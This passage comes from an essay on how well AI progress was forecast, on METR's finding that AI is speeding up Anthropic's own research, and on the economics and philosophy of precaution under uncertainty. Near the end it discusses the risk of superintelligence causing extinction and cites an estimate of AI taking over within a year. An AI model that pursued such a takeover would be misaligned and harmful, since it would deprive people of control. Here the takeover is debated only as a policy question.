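|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
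| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above the average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

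AI researchers' forecasts were furthest off about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected AI's ability to find something new to lag further behind its ability to answer hard questions with known answers.

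*AI 2027* was unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred. AI Futures Project put progress at about 75% of the scenario's pace in July 2026. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would have annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

Todd's comparison has some limits. He graded his own forecasts and chose which forecasts to discuss, although the institute wrote the panel's questions. Only five of his forecasts were formal. The outcome fell within his range for three of them, and the other two forecasts were much too low. Most of the measures concern programming, mathematics or sales, which AI companies were working hardest to improve, and none in the table concerns robots. The company leaders also answered different questions from everyone else, so his verdict on them is only a rough judgment.

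A different choice of predictions makes the leaders look much worse. The website AI Forecast Ledger (2026) grades what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. People are likely to remember a loud prediction because it was extreme, so such a list will contain more failures than a panel's answers to routine questions. Grading by deadline also treats a prediction that was a few months early the same as one that was decades early, and Amodei's was probably much closer than Musk's.

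### Failed predictions of human-level AI

Predictions of imminent human-level AI have been failing for decades. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years for a computer to beat the champion in a match. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be largely solved within a generation.

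These forecasters knew the technology better than almost anyone. Simon and Newell had helped write a program that proved theorems in logic, which most people find difficult. Tasks that people find easy, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, turned out to be much harder to program, although it was natural to expect that machines would soon manage them too.

The conjunction effect is a poor explanation for these failures. "Machines will do any work within 20 years" is a very broad claim, but it has no detailed story to make it persuasive. A better explanation is that the forecasters took success at a few tasks as evidence about all the others. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, may have done the same when he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five years. Radiologists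 also do other work, and the Ledger counts his prediction as a failure too.

This history is a fair objection to anyone who predicts a date for human-level AI based on an impressive demonstration. It is a weaker objection to a forecast that extrapolates from measurements over many years and many tasks, because nobody had such measurements in 1965.

### Past rates of change and recent trends

Forecasters who have measurements usually either assume that change will continue at its long-run average rate or extend the most recent trend. The two methods give similar forecasts when progress is steady, but very different ones soon after it has sped up.

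The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants in the 2022 tournament with two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat either formula. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such formulas. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the trend formula.

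A forecast of no change would have been nearly right about removing carbon dioxide from the air but useless for AI. Forecasts based on long-run averages also failed for AI, because progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time in 2024 when companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. These measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

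In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and the faster one continued. He also expected steady gains where growth was accelerating. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who expects another two points every six months will predict 10% two years after the 2% score, but a score that keeps doubling will reach 32%. Doubling can't continue for long on a test with a maximum of 100%, but it can continue long enough to make the 10% forecast badly wrong.

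Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, describes a similar experience with time horizons in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, meaning it could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person that long. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra predicted 24 to allow for some acceleration. Within weeks, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too low.

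Forecasts depend heavily on the period used to estimate the trend. The original trend was a doubling every seven months, but according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, horizons have doubled about every three and a half months among more recent models. Starting from five hours, the slower rate gives 16 hours after a year and the faster one gives 54. There is no formula for choosing the period, and one new model doesn't settle the choice either. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had too few long tasks to test such a capable model precisely.

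Recent trends can also lead forecasters to expect too much. Early AI programs succeeded at logic and board games, and Simon expected that success to extend to everything else. Forecasters take a bigger risk when they assume that progress will keep accelerating. *AI 2027* made this assumption, using a curve that reached infinity within four years. Mowshowitz points out that small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can greatly change when things happen, and he advises making plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027.

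### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The largest uncertainty in current forecasts is whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR examined this at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate relied on an index that combines many test scores. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

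Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the latter figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

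If AI really has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much, though she did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If each normally provides half and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total, because (1 + 3) / 2 = 2.
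2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, tripling the output with the same computers takes 3², or nine, times the labour.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits the calculation well. But people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the overall pace has risen by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give about 3.2 times the labour instead of nine.

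Even METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He writes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress this year to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Anthropic may also have been slow to recognise the change. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

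By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

Both findings could be correct. Waiting for experiments, the obstacle that a critic of *AI 2027* stressed, may hold back one company more than another. The companies also had different assessors, and neither company has published enough for outsiders to compare them properly. For a forecast of when a technology will first arrive, the fastest company matters more than the average one, because only one has to succeed. If the finding about Anthropic is right, it is therefore the more important one for timelines. But it covers one year at one company, and a forecaster who extends it to 2027 is again relying on a short recent trend.

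### From test scores to social effects and catastrophe

Someone who predicted AI's test scores well may still be wrong about its effects on society. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and he thinks they were right. The same people had greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Companies take time to change how they work, even when a model can solve nearly all of FrontierMath. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports that experts expect major social effects by 2040 but disagree widely about their speed and scale.

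Skill at traditional forecasting questions may not carry over to other kinds. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters at traditional questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how well they do at conditional questions, such as how a party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These are harder to score because at most one of the two futures being compared happens.

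There are almost no outcomes against which to score forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks. The superforecasters' larger errors about AI tests therefore don't show that the experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk is better than the superforecasters' 0.38%.

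Waiting won't do much to show which estimate is right either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI until 2100, and the experts gave it 97%. If humanity does survive until then, someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely to be correct should raise the probability that the superforecasters were right from 50% to only 50.7%.

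## What uncertain probabilities imply for precaution

People can often decide whether to guard against a harm without a precise forecast of it. They need to know what they would give up by taking the precaution, how much it would reduce the harm, and roughly how likely the harm is, counting every path to it that the precaution affects.

Suppose a town could spend $1 million to strengthen its river banks. A serious flood would do $50 million of damage, and the work would cut the chance of one in the next 20 years by a fifth. If the chance without the work is p, the work prevents on average p × 1/5 × $50 million, or p × $10 million, of damage. It is therefore worth its cost if p is above 10%.

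A consultant warns the council that a record storm could burst an old dam upstream. The chance of this is 2%, so if it were the only danger, the work would prevent $0.2 million of damage on average and wouldn't be worth doing. But melting snow, ordinary storms or a blocked bridge could also flood the town, and the chance of a flood from any cause is 15%. The work therefore prevents $1.5 million of damage on average, which justifies the cost. Even if a council member is right that the consultant's story is far-fetched, it would be a mistake to vote against the work for that reason.

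The council can count only the paths that the work affects. If 6 of the 15 percentage points come from rain overflowing the street drains, stronger river banks won't prevent those floods. The work then prevents 9% × 1/5 × $50 million, or $0.9 million, of expected damage, which is less than the work costs. The council must also subtract any harm the work does. If higher banks raised the chance of an equally costly flood downstream by one percentage point, that would add $0.5 million of expected damage and cancel the net benefit of the original plan.

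The council needs to know only that the chance is above 10%, not that it is exactly 15%. If one engineer says 5%, another says 25%, and both seem equally reliable, the average is still 15%. If the town must decide now or never, that average is enough. The disagreement matters more if the town can wait, because further study might settle it.

### Acting now or waiting

If the town acts now, it pays $1 million and still has a 12% chance of a flood. The expected cost is $1 million + 12% × $50 million = $7 million. If it never acts, the expected cost is 15% × $50 million = $7.5 million.

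It could also commission a study. To begin with an ideal case, suppose the study will show for certain whether a flood is coming, and that the work will cost the same and be just as effective afterwards. The town then pays for the work only if it needs it, but has no protection during the study. Suppose 5 of the 15 percentage points fall in that period:

- Expected damage during the study is 5% × 50 = $2.5 million.
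- There is a 10% chance that the study reveals a later flood. The town then pays $1 million for the work, which still fails four times out of five, so the expected cost in that case is 1 + 0.8 × 50 = $41 million. This contributes 10% × 41 = $4.1 million.

The total is $6.6 million, so waiting is better than acting now. If 10 of the 15 percentage points fall in the study period, the total is 10% × 50 + 5% × 41 = $7.05 million, and acting now is slightly better. The overall chance of a flood is 15% in both cases, but the decision depends on how much of that chance falls in the study period. People who agree about the size of a danger can therefore still disagree about whether to wait.

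The table shows the expected cost of waiting, in millions of dollars, when the study can be wrong whether or not a flood is coming. Acting now costs $7.00 million.

| Quality of the study | 5 points fall in the waiting period | 10 points fall in it |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 6.60 | 7.05 |
| Right 80% of the time | 6.95 | 7.31 |
| Right 70% of the time | 7.13 | 7.44 |
| No information | 7.45 | 7.50 |

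For example, a study that is right 80% of the time misses a fifth of the later floods and raises a false alarm in a fifth of the futures with no flood. If 5 percentage points of the flood probability fall in the waiting period, the expected cost of waiting is 2.5 + 8% × 41 + 2% × 50 + 17% × 1 = $6.95 million, which leaves almost no advantage to waiting. At 70% accuracy there is no advantage, although the study is still much better than a coin toss.

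A council that wants to wait should therefore say what it expects to learn and how likely the harm is in the meantime. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting, because the council is uncertain in every row of the table, including those where waiting is a mistake.

### Option value and irreversible choices

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) applied the idea to decisions such as whether to develop wild land. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) set out the model in its simplest form, with two periods and an irreversible development.

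A hypothetical forest would be worth 60 as farmland in each period. Left standing, it would be worth 20 in the first period and either 150 or 10 in the second, with equal probability, depending on whether biologists find anything valuable in it.

- Clearing it now is worth 60 + 60 = 120.
- Deciding now to keep it for good is worth 20 + 80 = 100, because 80 is the average of 150 and 10.
- Keeping it for now and deciding later is worth 20 + ½ × 150 + ½ × 60 = 125, because the owner will clear it if the biologists find nothing.

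An owner who ignores the possibility of learning more will compare 120 with 100 and clear the forest. Learning raises the value of leaving the forest alone from 100 to 125, and this difference of 25 is the option value in Fisher's model. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* prefers to count only the gain over the best choice available without waiting, which here is 125 minus 120, or 5. On either definition, the owner doesn't have to be averse to risk to benefit from waiting, because these values are all plain averages. The option value can't be negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it, but it is zero if nothing the owner might learn would change the decision.

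Option value may also be small compared with other considerations. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

Option value favors precaution in the forest example, but it can also favor waiting, because some precautions are hard to undo. The town can't get its $1 million back if the flood never comes. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, points out that irreversible damage is a reason to act early and irreversible spending is a reason to wait, and gives an example in which the two nearly balance.

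In the example, a government can spend $2 billion to end the emission of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, but in ten years that figure will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. About 2% of the pollutant disappears naturally each year, and the government discounts future costs at 4% a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, because the benefits are worth $2.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and acting only if the figure is $30, is better by $87 million. If the pollutant disappears at 1% a year instead, so that the damage is harder to reverse, acting now is better by $162 million.

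Pindyck then widened the uncertainty by changing the two possible figures to $0 and $40, with the pollutant again disappearing at 2% a year. The average is the same, yet the advantage of waiting grew to $506 million. The government will adopt the policy anyway if the damage turns out to be high. The wider range makes waiting more valuable because the government would have more reason to regret spending the $2 billion if the pollutant turned out to be harmless.

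Greater uncertainty can therefore be a reason to wait. That conclusion holds only if damage builds up gradually, as in Pindyck's example. It doesn't apply to a sudden disaster that could happen during the ten years, because the disaster would leave the government with nothing to decide. The economist Charles Sims writes that irreversible policy costs often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage, and re-examines that result for pollution that could pass a tipping point.

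Calling a harm irreversible is, by itself, a weak argument for precaution. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. The essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and adds that people who delay may miss their chance to act. For example, if an owner waits too long to protect a forest, someone else may clear it.

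### Versions of the precautionary principle

Governments have tried to write rules for such decisions into environmental law. The precautionary principle is a family of these rules that differ greatly in strength.

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under this rule, a council member could not oppose the river work just because the engineers aren't sure a flood will come, but could still argue that the work costs too much.

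The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, doesn't mention cost, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Stricter versions would ban an activity until its supporters show that it poses no appreciable risk.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) proposed a narrower rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Steel (2015), in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists four conditions under which Gardiner's rule recommends a precaution:

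- Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
- The precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe.
- It costs very little.
- Every alternative could lead to a catastrophe.

Steel objects that these conditions make the decision easy. When they hold, many rules that give different answers elsewhere would all support the precaution, so such cases give little guidance about harder ones. The river work fails at least two of the conditions, because the town has an estimate of the probability and the work prevents only one flood in five. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes whether Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions even in the standard environmental cases.

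Steel's own version of the precautionary principle has three parts. First, uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. Second, each use of the principle must state how much evidence it requires, how serious the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Third, the precaution must be proportionate, which Steel defines by two tests. The standard of evidence and harm that justifies the precaution must not also count against it, and if several precautions meet that condition, people should prefer the cheaper ones.

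### Whether the principle forbids everything

Steel's consistency test responds to the most common objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because every course carries risks. A country that rejects nuclear power because of possible accidents may burn more coal, and coal smoke also kills people.

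One reply is to apply the principle only to dangers supported by a minimum amount of evidence. This doesn't help if the precaution's own dangers meet the same threshold. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested judging a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On his view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, so the growth of resistant bacteria doesn't count. Steel rejects this reply because a sensible policy on antibiotics has to consider resistance.

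Steel would instead look for a standard under which the principle supports some policy without also ruling it out. For instance, hospitals might give antibiotics only before operations with a high risk of infection, if that kept the danger of resistance below the level that calls for a precaution. If no standard can do this, the principle can't justify the policy. Steel mentions the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as an action that might fail this test.

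This answers the charge of contradiction, but someone still has to choose the standard. Choosing it sensibly requires comparing the likelihood and size of the harms on both sides, much as the town did.

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration. He calls them truisms but thinks they are useful, because nearly a fifth of Americans in a 1998 poll agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until they were sure it was a problem. He thinks strong versions seem workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. People notice the risks that come easily to mind, and they often think about how bad an outcome would be without considering its probability.

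A detailed scenario can make this worse. After the consultant's story, council members can picture the dam bursting, but nobody has told them a story about the dangerous road junction that the town could have rebuilt with the same $1 million. In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) makes a similar point about civilisations, which could be so cautious that they fail to develop a technology they later need to survive.

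### Whether the principle is consistent with other rules

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that even a very weak version of the precautionary principle conflicts with other reasonable rules for making decisions. Under his version, people must reject an option that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to lead to disaster, provided that the disasters are equally bad and their probabilities are not negligible. A second rule allows a lower chance of disaster to make up for a worse chance of ordinary benefits. These two rules contradict each other when combined with two standard assumptions about preferences.

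Suppose that, in the town's case, a flood counts as a disaster and a 15% chance is sufficiently more than 12%. Peterson's version would then require the town to strengthen its banks at any price. Anyone who thinks $100 million would be too much is trading flood risk against money, so they can't accept Peterson's version without exceptions.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, made three objections:

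- Peterson assumes that people can list the possible outcomes. Many supporters think the principle matters most when they can't, as with the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer.
- People who regard disasters as a different kind of outcome will not accept that ordinary benefits can make up for them.
- Peterson's version compares only the most likely disaster under each option and ignores the rest.

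Boyer-Kassem illustrates the last objection with a leaking nuclear plant and two ways to repair it. Suppose one method has a 10% chance of killing the repair team, in a single type of accident. The other could kill them in any of five accidents, each with a 4% chance. Under Peterson's version, the second method is better because 4% is less than 10%, although it gives the team a 20% chance of dying overall. The town would make the same mistake if it judged its flood risk by the most likely story alone.

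Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replied that he could answer every objection, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, disagreed. The philosopher Rush Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, has since strengthened Peterson's case. His version applies only when each option has exactly one disastrous outcome, which avoids the problem with the repair team, and it allows for probabilities and values that people can't compare. It conflicts with even the weak claim that, in at least one choice, an option is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely than another to end in disaster.

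Stewart's result shows that people can't give avoiding disaster absolute priority and also make exceptions. This is hard to dispute, but it is less damaging to the principle than the word "incoherent" suggests, because supporters can drop the absolute priority and still give disasters a great deal of weight.

Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. A decision-maker starts with all the reasonable probabilities and keeps every option that has the best expected result under at least one of them. If several options remain, the decision-maker can use a more cautious rule to choose among them. If reasonable estimates of the town's flood risk run from 5% to 20%, doing nothing is best at the low end and strengthening the banks is best at the high end. A cautious council would then use the 20% estimate and strengthen the banks, because doing so lowers the expected cost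 from $10 million to $9 million. If the estimates ran only from 2% to 8%, strengthening the banks would never be the best option, so the council would not need the cautious rule.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for this kind of caution. People may be unsure of the probabilities and decide to assume unfavourable ones, or they may know the probabilities and still think bad outcomes deserve extra weight. Better forecasts would weaken the first reason but not the second.

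### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A precaution can be worthwhile at a very low probability if the possible loss is large enough. Sunstein writes that a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. If the town's possible loss were a million times larger, the $1 million of work would be worth doing at any probability above one in ten million.

Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2007, takes this reasoning to an absurd conclusion. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if you refuse. You give the threat a one in a trillion chance of being true. The stranger then says that a quadrillion people will die, which makes the expected number of deaths 1,000, and five dollars seems a small price to prevent them. If you lower your probability, the stranger can name a bigger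 number, so anyone willing to invent large enough numbers could control what you do.

Philosophers disagree about where the reasoning fails. Some would limit how much any outcome can count, but then a quadrillion deaths may be hardly worse than a trillion. Others argue that the probability should fall as the claimed number of deaths rises, because a liar can name a bigger number just as easily. If the probability falls at least as fast as the number grows, the expected number of deaths stops increasing.

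A more practical answer is to ask how the precaution changes the probability of disaster. Engineers can explain why stronger banks hold back a river, but nobody can explain why giving a stranger five dollars would make a magical massacre less likely rather than more likely. If both effects are equally likely, they cancel out, however many lives the stranger says are at stake.

Regulators often use a simpler rule and ignore any risk below a fixed threshold. This rule can fail for detailed scenarios. Suppose the threshold is one in 10,000, and the town's 15% flood risk consists of 15,000 separate scenarios, each with a one in 100,000 chance. Every scenario falls below the threshold, so a council that dismissed them one at a time would dismiss the whole 15%. Small risks also add up over time, as Mandel notes. A threshold therefore makes sense only for the total risk over the relevant period.

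Vivid stories are most dangerous when probabilities are very low, because people have little sense of the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million. If a flood would cost the town $2 billion, strengthening the banks would be worthwhile if the chance of a flood were above 0.25%. That threshold lies between the Istanbul forecasters' estimates without the invasion (0.14%) and with it (0.47%). A council that estimated the chance of a flood at 0.14% would do nothing, while one that had read a story and estimated it at 0.47% would start building, although neither had better evidence.

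When a decision depends on a very small probability, the estimate should not come from a story alone. The council should also look for records of similar floods.

### Cautious predictions and cautious decisions

"Conservative" can mean opposite things in a forecast and in a plan. The essay *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* quotes an example that Yudkowsky gave in 2001. To be conservative, someone estimating the income from a toll bridge would assume half the expected traffic, while the engineer designing the bridge would assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks.

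The essay applies this to AI researchers who think it is cautious to predict that advanced AI will have modest effects. If they also think there is a serious chance of much larger effects, preparing only for modest ones is not cautious, even if the prediction is. The essay is about probabilities such as one in ten, and it explicitly doesn't argue for making AI a priority if the risk is very small.

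The two kinds of caution are compatible. The forecaster for the town can refuse to believe the story about the dam without good evidence and still report a 15% chance of a flood. The council can then spend the $1 million even though it thinks a flood is unlikely. If no flood comes, that doesn't show that the forecast or the decision was wrong.

Forecasters cause problems when they try to be cautious on the council's behalf. Suppose the true chance is 5% and the forecaster reports 15% to be on the safe side. The work then appears to prevent $1.5 million of expected damage when it actually prevents $0.5 million, half of what it costs. If the council adds its own safety margin, it will waste even more. If a forecaster instead reports 5% when the evidence supports 15%, for fear of sounding alarmist, the council will reject work it should do. The council would do better with an honest number in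 both cases, because it could then decide openly how much extra to pay for safety.

Even a cautious engineer should not plan for every possibility. One reader of the essay compared planning for very powerful AI to worrying that a bridge will make its traffic go a million times faster. Engineers ignore that possibility because they have good reason to think it can't happen. But they do plan for heavy trucks, even on a bridge that will mostly carry cars.

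## The dispute over acting before AI timelines are known

A town council can estimate the chance of a flood from records of past floods, but nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes. People who want early action on AI therefore have to defend a probability without one, or argue that acting early doesn't require a probability.

### Whether anyone can justify the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore existing estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A car insurer can justify an estimate with data on similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts. But a forecaster of extinction from AI has no similar cases or accepted theory to use, so the estimate is a guess. In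 the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at almost zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record, normally a reason to trust a guess, can't help here. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. If the questions covered the whole range of probabilities from 0% to 100%, showing that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster would take about a hundred million forecasts, even under a scoring rule that heavily penalizes errors on rare events.

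That number is so large partly because very few of the imagined questions concern rare events. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. But we would still learn little about anyone's skill at forecasting AI from questions about rare storms or bank failures, so the objection about similar cases remains.

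Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development, and favour policies that make sense under many estimates of the risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens arguments against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader added that a good policy should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom has the burden of proof. That principle is reasonable, but it doesn't settle who is imposing on whom, because a company that builds a dangerous AI also exposes people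 to a risk they never agreed to.

Another reader argued that a forecast of catastrophe already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. If astronomers expected to deflect every dangerous asteroid, they would put the risk of an impact near zero, but cancelling the deflection programme for that reason would be a mistake. A government needs to know how much a policy would change the risk, which a single probability of extinction doesn't measure.

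In *Science and speculation*, Cotra (2026) disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger but has some sympathy for their standard of evidence. She compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even though a rumour can be real evidence. She expects that if governments relaxed the standard, vaccine bans would come sooner than well-designed AI rules.

Cotra worries that science is too slow to keep up with AI. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the Earth, and scientists took about 80 years to reach anything like a consensus. In a METR experiment, the AI tools of early 2025 seemed to make programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to test the tools of late 2025, some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they didn't want to risk having to work without AI. She still thinks researchers have a chance of agreeing in time on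 enough facts to justify serious technical standards.

People remember Arrhenius because he was right, which makes him a favourable example. But Cotra doesn't need most speculative warnings to be right. She argues that a standard of proof that takes decades to meet is useless against a danger that might arrive within a few years. Someone who expects slow progress can accept everything she says about science and still prefer to wait.

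### Acting without a date

Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say they don't know when superintelligence will arrive and don't need to know. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* compares their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard. He warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but he could not have told it that the first one would be ready to test in six years. They add that not knowing when superintelligence will arrive is different from knowing that it is far away.

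In the essay *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky and Soares, would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Their argument does not depend on the date, because they expect human extinction whenever superintelligence is built, if it is built with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

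That condition makes the date more important. If superintelligence arrives in 2028, its builders will probably use something like today's methods, whereas by 2060 they may understand it much better. The argument also depends entirely on the probability of disaster once superintelligence exists, which critics such as Bentham's Bulldog put far lower.

Szilard's warning shows another difficulty with acting early. He was right that a nuclear bomb could be built, but he feared that Germany would build it first. Germany never came close, and the United States built and used one. A policy aimed only at Germany would have missed the American bomb.

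MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give a reason to prepare that doesn't depend on AI killing anyone. They think AI that speeds up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, including new weapons, new ways to seize power and disputes over resources in space. They argue that these problems can't all be left to a well-behaved superintelligence, because some will arise before it exists and some opportunities to deal with them will close early.

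For example, countries might agree on how to share resources in space while none knows which will reach them first. Once one country has a clear lead, it has little reason to sign. This argument requires only that the lead comes before the agreement, whether in 2028 or 2045.

The drawback of writing rules early is that people know less. Lawmakers who passed a law on the rights of digital minds now would be guessing what those minds will be like. MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend improving how institutions make decisions in general, which is useful even if nobody correctly predicts which problem will come first.

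### Proposals to slow down

Paul Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Speaking as a private citizen in the November 2026 podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the chance of AI taking over within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. He also put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down.

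Assuming that only superintelligence could take over, these numbers imply a more than 30% chance that it would do so if it arrived that soon. A reader can therefore accept Christiano's timeline but reject his estimate of the risk, for instance because they are more confident in alignment.

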